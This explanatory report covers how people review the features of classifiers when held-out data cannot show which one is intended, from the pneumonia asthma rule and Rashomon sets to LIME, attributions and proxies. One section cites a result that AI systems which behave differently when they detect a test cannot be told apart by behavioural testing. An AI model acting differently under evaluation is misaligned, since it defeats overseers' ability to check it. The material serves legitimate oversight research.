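# Reviewing the features a classifier uses when no test data can show which classifier is right

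## Choosing among classifiers that fit the same data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as patients into high and low risk. A training procedure fits its sorting rule to past cases whose answers are known. Often many different rules fit those cases about equally well, so accuracy cannot settle which one to use. One way to choose is feature review, in which a person reads the features a classifier relies on, together with its accuracy, and accepts the classifier, rejects it or asks for another. A feature is any property of the input that a classifier can use, such as a column in a table, a word, a region of an image, or a direction in a neural network's internal activity.

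### The asthma rule

A model of pneumonia risk shows why people would want to review the features a classifier uses. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained the model to estimate a patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. A history of asthma lowered the model's estimated risk. Doctors believe asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a hospital that followed the model might have sent asthmatic patients home.

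The pattern was an old acquaintance. In the mid-1990s a research project had compared several learning methods on pneumonia records, and neural networks came out most accurate. A less accurate method produced "if … then" rules that people could read, and among them was the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. They thought it over and answered that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. That treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. (The 2015 paper states this explanation flatly. In Caruana's later telling it is the doctors' informed guess.)

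Because the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural network almost certainly had too, and it might have learned others that nobody could see. The team set the network aside and used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that a person could find and change.

The 2015 model kept this readability at higher accuracy. It computes risk as a sum of separate curves, one for each of 46 features plus ten for pairs of features, so a doctor can see everything the model does in 56 graphs. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The second graph showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Later graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which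 the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these effects too.

Measuring accuracy on the hospital records could not have revealed any of this. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes data on 14,199 adult inpatients with pneumonia, split at random into 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. Asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set and had usually survived, so "low risk" counted as a correct answer. Caruana (2022) later wrote on a slide that the test set rewards the model for predicting these things.

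Ambrosino and colleagues recognized the general problem, though they do not mention the asthma rule. Their models predicted death among people who received hospital care. Using those predictions to decide whom to send home assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often outside it. Because the records include no outpatients, no test set drawn from those records can check this assumption.

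### Shortcuts and ambiguous data

*Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, by Weld and Bansal, explains the usual procedure for training and testing a classifier to non-specialists. Developers collect cases with known answers, called labels. They fit the classifier to some of these cases, the training data, and hold out the rest. Held-out accuracy is the share of the held-out cases that the classifier gets right. Because the classifier was not trained on those cases, this share is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new cases of the same sort. Weld and Bansal list a mismatch between test cases and real use among the reasons why even a perfect test score may not justify trusting a classifier.

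A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but not where the classifier will be used. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) deliberately added one to images of handwritten digits by putting a small grey patch in a corner of each. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images got 99.6% of the training digits right but only 55% of the test digits. Without the patches, the same kind of network got 98% of the training digits and 96% of the test digits right. The test revealed the failure because the shades no longer matched the digits. If they had still matched, as they would in a random split of the training images, held-out accuracy would presumably have been excellent.

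The intended classifier makes decisions for the reasons its users want, and so should keep working when conditions change. Which classifier is the intended one depends on how it will be used. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would benefit from using the asthma pattern, since asthmatic patients did die less often under existing treatment. The same pattern is a shortcut if the classifier is used to decide which patients to send home.

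Ambiguous data are data on which the intended classifier and a shortcut classifier give the same answers. Another dataset that Ross and colleagues constructed is a clear example. It contains images of five pixels by five, in two classes. In every image of one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours; in the other class, neither was true. A classifier could use either the corners or the top-middle pixels and be right every time. More images of this kind would not show which rule it used, because that requires an image that meets one condition but not the other, and the dataset has none. Retraining from new random starting points did not reveal that a second rule was available, because the network settled on the corners each time.

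The pneumonia records slightly favored an unintended classifier over the intended one. The intended classifier would label many asthmatic patients "high risk", and those labels would count as mistakes when scored against the records. Someone who wants the intended classifier may therefore have to accept a slightly lower score on the available data.

### The Rashomon set

This is one reason to look beyond the single best-scoring classifier to everything that scores nearly as well. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best:

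$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$, a number that grows with its errors, $f^*$ is a model with the lowest loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the set contains only models that tie for the lowest loss, and a larger margin can only add models. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a drop in accuracy of 1–3% as a typical margin. Some authors compute the loss on the training data and others on held-out data. Listing every near-best neural network is generally infeasible, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) works with those that particular training procedures produce.

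The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman (2001) applied the idea to statistics, where different models can fit the same data about equally well. If one wants the best equation that uses five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 combinations, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and no variable appears in all three. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

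Different classifiers can fit the same data partly because features overlap. Breiman reanalysed records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables, and his method singled out variables 12 and 17. A model using either variable alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did no better. The two variables were highly correlated, so either could replace the other, and the error rate gave no basis for choosing between the two single-variable models.

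In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of classifier on 23 features of people's credit histories to predict who would default on a loan. They measured how much a classifier relied on a feature by scrambling that feature's values and recording how much the classifier's loss rose.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Rise in loss: outside risk score | Rise in loss: credit inquiries, last 6 months | Rise in loss: share of revolving credit in use |
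|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The accuracies vary by two points or more from one test split to the next, so the differences in accuracy between the rows mean little. But the models differ greatly in how much they rely on particular features. Logistic regression relies heavily on the share of revolving credit in use, which the additive model does not need.

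If future applicants resemble past ones, a lender's choice of model should not matter according to learning theory, at least among models of equal complexity, as Rudin and colleagues themselves note. The choice starts to matter when that resemblance breaks down. If a change in the law altered how lenders record inquiries, for example, the additive model would become less accurate, while boosted trees would be almost unaffected. The models' accuracy figures would not reveal this difference in advance.

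Breiman's remedy was to average many models, which often improves accuracy and makes the result more stable. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) raises the objection that many different averages may also fit equally well. Averaging also doesn't remove a shortcut that all the models share. It would have done little for the pneumonia patients, because the rule learner, the logistic regression and the 2015 model had all learned that asthma lowers risk.

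### Feature review as a loop

Feature review uses something that is not in the data at all, a person's knowledge of the subject. Call each trained classifier put before the reviewer a candidate. The review then goes round in four steps:

1. The reviewer sees the features that the candidate relies on, and its accuracy.
2. The reviewer judges whether those features are sensible grounds for the decision at hand.
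3. The reviewer accepts the candidate, which ends the review, or rejects it.
4. After a rejection, the reviewer requests another candidate that fits the data about as well on different grounds, and returns to step 1.

Ross and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement, in which they train a series of classifiers, each pushed away from the features that earlier ones used, and an expert picks the one that is right for the best reasons. Rudin and colleagues report that in their experience, for which they give no figures, users rarely settle for the first readable model, because they see flaws that they could fix.

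The pneumonia team completed only part of this cycle. They rejected the neural network without seeing its features, because of what a different model had learned from the same records. They could also repair their logistic regression by changing a weight instead of requesting a new one.

Step 1 requires a candidate that a person can read. Breiman thought that accurate models would have to be complicated, leaving a reviewer little to look at. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues against this from Breiman's own observation that many models can fit the same data well. When many do, some are likely to be simple. On the loan data, a decision tree with seven end points scored about 72%, level with the complicated models. The argument is strongest for tables in which each column means something. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a reviewer of image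 classifiers needs some other form of display.

Step 2 needs a reviewer who knows which features ought to matter. The asthma rule was easy to question, even without a medical background, as Caruana remarks, although it took doctors to explain why it was there. Other graphs in the 2015 model are harder to judge. Predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Retirement and a change of insurance might explain the earlier jump. Doctors treating the very old less aggressively might explain the later one, or it might be an accident of fitting. Caruana and colleagues leave the question open. The graph for heart rate is strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The records turned out to contain no values in that range, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

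A feature that looks odd may be a dangerous shortcut, a quirk of record-keeping or a true fact that the reviewer did not know. A reviewer can therefore err by accepting a classifier that relies on a shortcut or by rejecting a sound one. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that readable models let users decide whether to trust them, rather than creating trust.

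In all these situations, developers lack labelled cases on which the candidate classifiers disagree. For pneumonia, these would be asthmatic patients treated at home, with a record of who survived. Developers should get such cases where they can, and Ross and colleagues suggest starting by labelling the examples on which the classifiers in their series disagree. But often developers cannot get them, and Caruana and colleagues observe that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to obtain cleaner data.

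### Two other checks

Feature review is different from checking single predictions, though people sometimes confuse the two. Caruana and colleagues showed how to check single predictions with a second model, which estimates the risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, too many to read through, so they displayed the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, and the display listed 40 past hospital visits and 19 inpatient stays in the last twelve months. A doctor would find that reasonable and might well rely on the prediction, but would have learned nothing about the thousands of terms that weren't displayed. Similarly, someone could check the pneumonia model's predictions for a hundred patients without asthma and never come across the asthma graph. Rejecting a classifier in feature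 review also takes it out of use for everyone, whereas overruling one prediction leaves it in use for the next patient.

Testing on new labelled data measures how well a classifier performs under new conditions. It doesn't require anyone to understand the features, and it can catch a shortcut that no reviewer would have thought of. When the new cases cover the conditions of use, it is a stronger check than reviewing the features, but it can be hard to tell whether they do. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to test their rules on data from a study that followed outpatients as well as inpatients. If doctors in that study decided who could stay at home, the asthmatic outpatients were probably the mildest cases, and a model that treated asthma as harmless might have passed that test too.

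## What theory says the check can establish

Feature review matters most when the available data are ambiguous. In 2024 Sam Marks, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, defined this situation as a precise problem, which he called discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers. The task is to determine which of two classifiers is the intended one when they agree on every available input.

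### Classifiers that agree on every available case

The task covers a range of inputs $D$, each with a correct label, and the available data come from only a part of it, $A$. The two classifiers satisfy

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } A,$$

but one of them is more accurate on $D$ as a whole. Whoever tries to solve the problem may use data from $A$ and may look inside both classifiers. Labelled cases on which the classifiers disagree are off limits, because they would give the answer away.

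In the hard version of the problem, the solver sees no task inputs from outside $A$. In the relaxed version, the solver may see such inputs, including ones on which the classifiers disagree, but not their correct labels. Both versions allow other unlabelled data, such as the general text used to train a language model.

One of Marks's examples is a diamond in a vault. One classifier detects whether the diamond is still there, and the other detects whether it appears on the vault's camera. They agree as long as nobody tampers with the camera.

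Number theory provides an easily checked example. The Fermat test checks whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ on division by a whole number $n$, for every $a$ from 1 to $n-1$. All primes pass. Almost all composite numbers fail, but the Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561, also pass. So "is prime" and "passes the Fermat test" are behaviourally identical on the numbers from 2 to 560 but differ at 561. In the hard version, the solver never sees 561. In the relaxed version, the solver may learn that the classifiers disagree about 561 but is not told whether it is prime.

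Anyone can label 561 by working out that it is 3 × 11 × 17. The relaxed version is therefore a problem only for tasks where the solver can't work out the answer, such as predicting what would happen to an asthmatic patient whom doctors have never treated at home.

### Why accuracy cannot decide

If two classifiers give the same answers on all the data, they have the same accuracy on that data and the same value for any other score that depends only on answers and labels.

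Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a more general version for AI systems that converse or take actions. He makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- Some possible systems behave differently depending on signs that a test is under way.
- At least two systems behave identically in the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

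The two systems are then equally likely to produce any given test record, so no rule for reading the record can tell them apart better than chance.

In his example, a character must cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the bridge, so a character that recognises lava and one that only follows guardrails both get across. In real use, half the layouts have no guardrails, and the character that follows guardrails fails in those. Testing on ten thousand more layouts with guardrails would not have revealed this flaw.

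The proof is short because the existence of an indistinguishable pair is already part of the third assumption. Santos-Grueiro therefore calls the result conditional, not a universal impossibility. But for classifiers on ambiguous data, the third assumption holds by definition, and the second is unnecessary because a shortcut classifier doesn't have to detect that it is being tested.

The theorem does not rule out using knowledge from other sources. Someone who knew that a training procedure nearly always picks up a certain kind of rule could guess that it had done so again, much as one could have guessed that the network of Ross and colleagues would use the corner pixels. Evidence from inside a system might also show which classifier is right. Santos-Grueiro considers this possible but unproven, because researchers still have to show that a given internal feature reflects the intended behaviour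 and not a superficial rule of thumb.

### What a list of features adds

A reviewer who reads the features may be able to tell such classifiers apart, but choosing which one to keep also requires knowledge of the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove that an explanation derived from a model alone can help a person predict what the model will do. Without knowledge of the task, however, the explanation cannot help them judge whether the model is right, beyond what they learn from seeing its prediction, because the input and the model together determine the explanation, so it contains no further information about the correct answer.

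Their example is an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding any human language. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but it can't tell whether the model is right to do so. The theorem is about single predictions, but the same reasoning applies to reviewing a whole classifier, because the list of features also comes from the classifier alone.

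Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of knowledge people can apply. The first is relevance, which is whether the model should use a feature at all. Many people would say that a model predicting reoffending should not use race. The second is mechanism, which is whether the feature shifts the prediction in the right direction. If people know that more educated people reoffend less, they can object to a model that predicts reoffending because someone is well educated. The asthma rule looks wrong in its mechanism, since asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia.

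In the Fermat test example, the outcome of the review depends on what the reviewer knows. A mathematician who sees that a classifier computes remainders of $a^n$ will recognise the test and know that it has exceptions, while anyone else will see an unfamiliar formula that classified all 559 numbers correctly. Marks himself expects review to be difficult when one classifier tracks what is true and the other tracks what people believe. His argument is covered later, with his experiments.

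*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) considers an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely every combination of evidence and outcome is and always takes the best action. If this decision-maker already has the input and the model's prediction, an explanation computed from those two things never improves the decision. On this view, explanations help people only because people don't use all the information in front of them.

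This result does not apply to behaviourally identical classifiers, because they make the same predictions on the same inputs using different features, so nobody could compute the features from the inputs and predictions. Even an ideal decision-maker can therefore learn from the list of features, provided they have the knowledge of the task that the alien lacked, which is how often classifiers that rely on such features turn out to be the intended ones.

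### The review as a noisy test

Because no reviewer has perfect knowledge, we can treat feature review like a medical test that sometimes gives the wrong result. The rates below are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's own. Measured rates of human error are in the section on studies of people.

Let $p$ be the share of candidates that are as intended, $a$ the share of those that the reviewer accepts, and $f$ the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unwanted candidates that the reviewer accepts. Then

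$$P(\text{intended} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose that 30% of candidate classifiers are as intended, and that the reviewer accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Acceptance then raises the probability that a classifier is as intended from 30% to about 66% (0.27/0.41), but about one in three accepted classifiers is still not as intended.

To raise the share of acceptances that are right from 66% to 95%, the reviewer would have to cut the false acceptance rate from 20% to about 2%. Accepting every candidate that is as intended, while still accepting 20% of the others, would raise the share only to 68%. The quality of the candidates matters a great deal. If 60% of them were as intended, 87% of the original reviewer's acceptances would be right, and if only 5% were, 19% would be. Someone who wants a more trustworthy result could therefore improve the training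 procedure instead of the reviewer.

After a rejection, the probability that the accepted candidate is as intended depends on where the replacements come from. If each replacement is an independent draw from the same source, the probability stays at 66% however many candidates the reviewer rejects first. The reviewer looks at 2.4 candidates on average before accepting one.

This assumes that the reviewer knows the share of good candidates. If the reviewer doesn't, a long run of rejections is a reason to doubt the source, and therefore the candidate that is finally accepted. Suppose the share is equally likely to be 30% or zero. A candidate accepted at the first attempt then has a 44% probability of being as intended. After five rejections in a row, a share of zero becomes much more plausible, and a candidate accepted at the sixth attempt has only about a 20% probability of being as intended.

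Replacements may also be harder to judge than the candidates they replace. A proxy is a feature that seems acceptable but carries information about one the reviewer would reject, as a postcode can carry information about race. If all the unwanted replacements rely on proxies and the reviewer accepts 60% of those replacements, the probability that an accepted replacement is as intended is 0.27/0.69, or about 39%.

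Removing one shortcut can make a model depend more on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives an example with a single training case, in which the target is 2 and three features, one genuine and two shortcuts, each equal 1. The training method picks the weights that fit this case with the smallest sum of squares, so each feature gets a weight of 2/3. If one shortcut is removed, the genuine feature and the remaining shortcut each get a weight of 1. A reviewer who recognised only the removed shortcut will think the new model is better than it is.

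The worst case for repeated requests is a source that never produces an intended classifier. If the false acceptance rate is 20%, the reviewer rejects ten candidates in a row with probability $0.8^{10}$, about 11%, and accepts an unwanted classifier the other 89% of the time. To keep the chance of accepting one below 5% over ten requests, the false acceptance rate would have to be about 0.5%. Limiting the number of requests would also help, as would agreeing beforehand that the review may end with no classifier.

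### Rejecting a sound classifier

In the example, the reviewer rejects one intended candidate in ten. Reviewing another candidate can make up for this, unless the mistake is systematic. Suppose every intended classifier relies on a feature that the reviewer wrongly considers absurd, so the reviewer accepts only 10% of them. The probability that an accepted candidate is as intended then drops from 66% to 0.03/0.17, or about 18%. Asking for more candidates doesn't help, because the reviewer will make the same mistake about each intended one.

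Chen and colleagues describe a feature that could easily cause such a mistake. A model for spotting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as an important sign of a fake. They first present this as a feature that people would rightly dismiss as irrelevant, but later explain why it works. Crowdworkers wrote the dataset's fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a visit are less likely to mention details such as a street or a neighbourhood.

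The right response for a reviewer depends on which explanation is correct. If "Chicago" works only because of how researchers collected the fakes, it is a shortcut, and the reviewer is right to reject the model. If it works because liars name the city where guests would name the street, the word reflects a real difference between lies and honest reviews, but it would be useless for hotels in Boston. In that case, it might be best to ask for a model that measures vagueness about places. A reviewer who sees only the word and its weight cannot tell which explanation is correct.

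Chen and colleagues suggest telling people how accurate the model is when it relies on an odd feature, such as 90% when "Chicago" is important. They also hope that people can learn from surprising features and judge better the next time. The accuracy figure would keep people from hastily rejecting a sound model, but it would also keep them from rejecting one that relies on a shortcut if the figure came from cases in the same collection of fakes.

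### What a drop in accuracy means

Similarly, a fall in accuracy when developers remove a feature does not show that the feature was useful rather than a shortcut. If the test data contain the shortcut, as the pneumonia records did, removing it will usually lower accuracy too.

Khani and Liang trained a network to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing lipstick. They also gave it a yes-or-no entry for whether each celebrity was wearing earrings, which are often worn with lipstick. They then trained it again without that entry.

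| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings entry | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the entry lowered overall accuracy by one point. But accuracy rose in both groups where earrings suggest the wrong answer, by 26 points in the smaller one. If the four groups were the same size, earrings would not help predict lipstick, and the same group accuracies would average 73% with the entry and 78% without it. Whether the removal improved the classifier depends on the mix of people it will be used on, and the overall test score reflects only the mix in the dataset.

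Here the developers could at least look at the 3.4%. In fully ambiguous data, that group and the group with lipstick only are both empty, leaving only cases where the shortcut gives the right answer.

A drop need not mean that the model has lost any information at all. Khani and Liang show this with a model that predicts a number, $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are genuine features. The shortcut is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, so it adds nothing that the genuine features don't already contain. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$, which reveals nothing about $z_2$. Again the training method picks the smallest weights that fit:

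- Without the shortcut, it puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and none on $z_2$.
- With the shortcut, it puts a weight of 1 on $z_1$ and 1 on $s$, which amounts to $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

The true weight on $z_2$ is 2. The model with the shortcut comes closer to it when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, because the shortcut then happens to fill a gap in the training data with a reasonable guess. Outside that range, the guess is bad. In the paper's experiments with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference in accuracy shrank as training examples were added, as one would expect if gaps in the data caused it.

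Small changes in accuracy are a poor guide to whether a classifier is the intended one. If accuracy falls by a point when a reviewer removes a suspicious feature, the feature may have been a shortcut, real evidence, or a lucky guess about cases missing from the training data. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is also hard to interpret, because the classifier may now be using a proxy for the removed feature. A collapse in accuracy is a useful warning, because a classifier that can barely do the task on the available data is unlikely to be the intended one.

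### When a few labels are worth more

All these uncertainties would shrink if developers could label some cases on which the candidates disagree. Guo and colleagues offer a way to compare the two options. They define the value of any piece of evidence as the improvement it allows in the average result of the best possible decisions:

$$\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$$

$R_V$ is the average payoff to an ideal decision-maker who sees the evidence $V$, and $R_\varnothing$ is the payoff to one who decides without it. Evidence that could never change the decision has no value.

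The reviewer described earlier accepts 90% of intended candidates and 20% of the others. Suppose using an intended classifier has a value of 1, using an unwanted one has a value of −1, and rejecting a candidate has a value of 0. Without any evidence, the best policy is to reject everything, because 70% of candidates are unwanted, and this yields 0. Following the review yields 0.27 − 0.14 = 0.13 per candidate, so that is the review's value. If an unwanted classifier did twice as much harm, following the review would yield −0.01. The ideal decision-maker would then ignore the review and reject everything, so the review would be worth nothing.

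Now suppose developers can label cases on which intended and unwanted classifiers disagree. The labels are imperfect, so an intended classifier matches each label 90% of the time and an unwanted classifier 10%. These rates are also invented, and the calculation assumes that all errors are independent.

| Evidence | Intended candidates accepted | Accepted candidates that are as intended | Payoff per candidate |
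|---|---|---|---|
| Feature review | 90% | 66% | 0.13 |
| One label | 90% | 79% | 0.20 |
| Feature review and one label | 81% | 95% | 0.23 |
| Majority of three labels | 97% | 94% | 0.27 |
| Certain knowledge | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

A single label of this quality is more informative than the review, and three labels bring developers most of the way to certainty. Where such labels are cheap, developers should buy them first. A review still adds information to a single label, and developers who review first need a label for only the 41% of candidates that pass.

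The order can reverse if labels are very expensive or, as in the pneumonia case, unethical to collect. It can also reverse if labels are much less informative than in the table. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients treated at home die if the doctors are right, and 1% if the model is right. Most patients survive either way, so one patient's outcome is weak evidence about which is right. On average, developers would have to follow about 40 to 70 patients to learn as much as they would from one label in the table.

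Developers also need to know which cases to label. In the relaxed version of Marks's problem, they have two classifiers and a supply of unlabelled inputs, so they can run both classifiers and pick out the inputs on which the two disagree. In the hard version they have no such inputs, and somebody must first think of the kind of case on which the classifiers would disagree. A reviewer who notices a strange feature, such as the asthma rule, can think of such a case.

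Nguyen and Ghose (2023) argue in *Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?* that reading explanations to decide what to label is a form of active learning, which means choosing the most useful cases to label next. They set limits on how many explanations a person can read and how many labels annotators can supply. They say these limits are typically hundreds of explanations and hundreds to thousands of labels, out of possibly millions of unlabelled cases. Their method is to find cases with similar explanations but different predictions, then request labels for more cases like them.

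In a first test on short texts labelled for sentiment, this method produced a more accurate classifier than random choice or two standard methods of active learning. The evidence is slight because the test used one dataset, four runs, and a formula in place of the person. The test also did not involve a shortcut shared by all the available data, so it shows that explanations may help to choose labels, but not that they find the labels that would expose a shortcut.

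The values in the table are also what an ideal decision-maker would get from the evidence, and a real reviewer may get much less. Guo and colleagues therefore measure a second quantity, behavioural value, which is how much an explanation improves people's actual decisions. They tried this on two networks, one trained with toxic comments and one without. A language model, standing in for a human reviewer, had to tell which network it was reviewing. It saw between one and five of the network's most important internal features. The researchers had extracted these with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the reviewed network's activity into many features, few of them active at once.

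For an ideal decision-maker, three features held nearly all the useful information, and a fourth and fifth added almost nothing. Seeing one or two features did not improve the simulated reviewer's accuracy, seeing three raised it by two percentage points, and seeing five raised it by four. The reviewer did not use most of the information in the display. Better training in reading the features might help this reviewer more than a longer list would.

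## Tests of whether the displayed features are the ones the classifier uses

A reviewer can judge a classifier only by the features an explanation lists, so even a careful reviewer will misjudge the classifier if the list is wrong. An explanation is faithful if it lists the features the classifier uses. Some methods of producing explanations guarantee faithfulness, while others only estimate which features the classifier uses.

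### How developers make the list

With a simple model, developers can copy the list from the model itself. Logistic regression computes a score

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p$$

and converts it into a probability, so the weights $w$ are a complete account of what the model does with each column. An additive model, like the 2015 pneumonia model, replaces each term $w_jx_j$ with a curve $f_j(x_j)$, and its graphs are exact in the same way. People can still misread an exact list. The weight for income is a thousand times larger if the column records thousands of pounds instead of pounds, for example, so the largest weight need not belong to the most influential feature.

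A neural network contains no such list, so developers have to estimate one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which needs only the classifier's outputs and explains one prediction at a time:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered versions of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing.
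3. Run the classifier on every version and record the probability it gives.
4. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which parts are present, using only a few parts, and display its weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

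Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for $z$, an altered version of the original input $x$, and $z'$ indicates which parts of $x$ are present in $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger when $z$ is closer to $x$, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the list short.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% held-out accuracy. The displayed words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. (Their experiments with people come later, with the other studies of reviewers.)

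The result depends on settings that the developer chooses. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a message contains at least one of the words "Posting" and "Host", and 0 otherwise. A message containing both words has four versions, with both words present, either one deleted, or both deleted. If all four versions count equally, the fitted weight is 0.5 for each word. If each deletion cuts a version's influence to a tenth, the same classifier gives a fitted weight of only 0.09 for each word, because deleting one word alone doesn't change the output.

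LIME also cannot show a feature that its parts cannot express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no selection of image patches would explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned images "retro". They suggest showing users how well the linear model fits the altered versions, to warn them when the fit is poor.

An input gradient gives the slope of the classifier's output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a neural network, software can compute all the slopes in one pass. The slopes are exact, but they can be bad estimates of the effects of larger changes. For example, if a classifier's probability is $1/(1+e^{-10x})$, then at $x = 1$ the probability is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.0005, which makes $x$ look unimportant. But $x$ is the only input this classifier uses, and changing it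 to −1 would reduce the probability to almost zero.

Two other common methods compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image or the average training case. For each feature, Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the prediction along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the change in that feature. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over all possible orders. Both produce attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that attributions have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the choice of baseline. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

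Language models can also write the list in words. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers using only their output probabilities. A language model drafts a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the picture for the chosen class. Two language-model agents then criticise and rewrite the description according to whether the score rose, and the words from the best descriptions become the list. This list too is an estimate, because if a picture of a bird on a lake scores highly, the classifier may be responding to the bird, the water, or something the generator added that wasn't in the description.

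### Two identical columns

Even an exact list can mislead a reviewer about what a rejection will achieve. Imagine a town with two postcodes, each home to only one ethnic group. A lender's table has a column for group and a column for postcode, both coded 0 or 1, and the two columns are identical for every resident. Three sets of weights produce the same scores:

| Weights (group, postcode) | Features on the list | Score when both are 1 | Score when only group is 1 | Score when only postcode is 1 |
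|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Group | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Group and postcode | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | Postcode | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No resident belongs in the last two columns of the table, so the data cannot distinguish the three classifiers. A reviewer who sees the weights (2, 0) will probably reject the classifier for using ethnic group. If the developers delete the group column and retrain, the weights become (0, 2). The new list shows only postcode, but every resident gets the same score as before.

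Postcode is now a proxy for ethnic group. Both lists are faithful, since each classifier uses the column it displays. But the reviewer has only replaced one column with the other, and the two classifiers will make the same decisions until people start moving between the postcodes.

Real proxies are seldom perfect copies of a rejected feature, but an imperfect proxy can still carry most of the same information. A column with a correlation of 0.9 with the rejected feature can account for 81% of its variation. Weak proxies can also add up. If ten columns each account for a quarter of the variation and their errors are independent, together they account for about 77%, yet a reviewer could look at each column and find nothing wrong. Reviewers can check for proxies by trying to predict the rejected feature from the remaining columns. Success shows that a replacement classifier could be using a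 proxy, but doesn't prove that it is, because a column such as income may also have a legitimate use.

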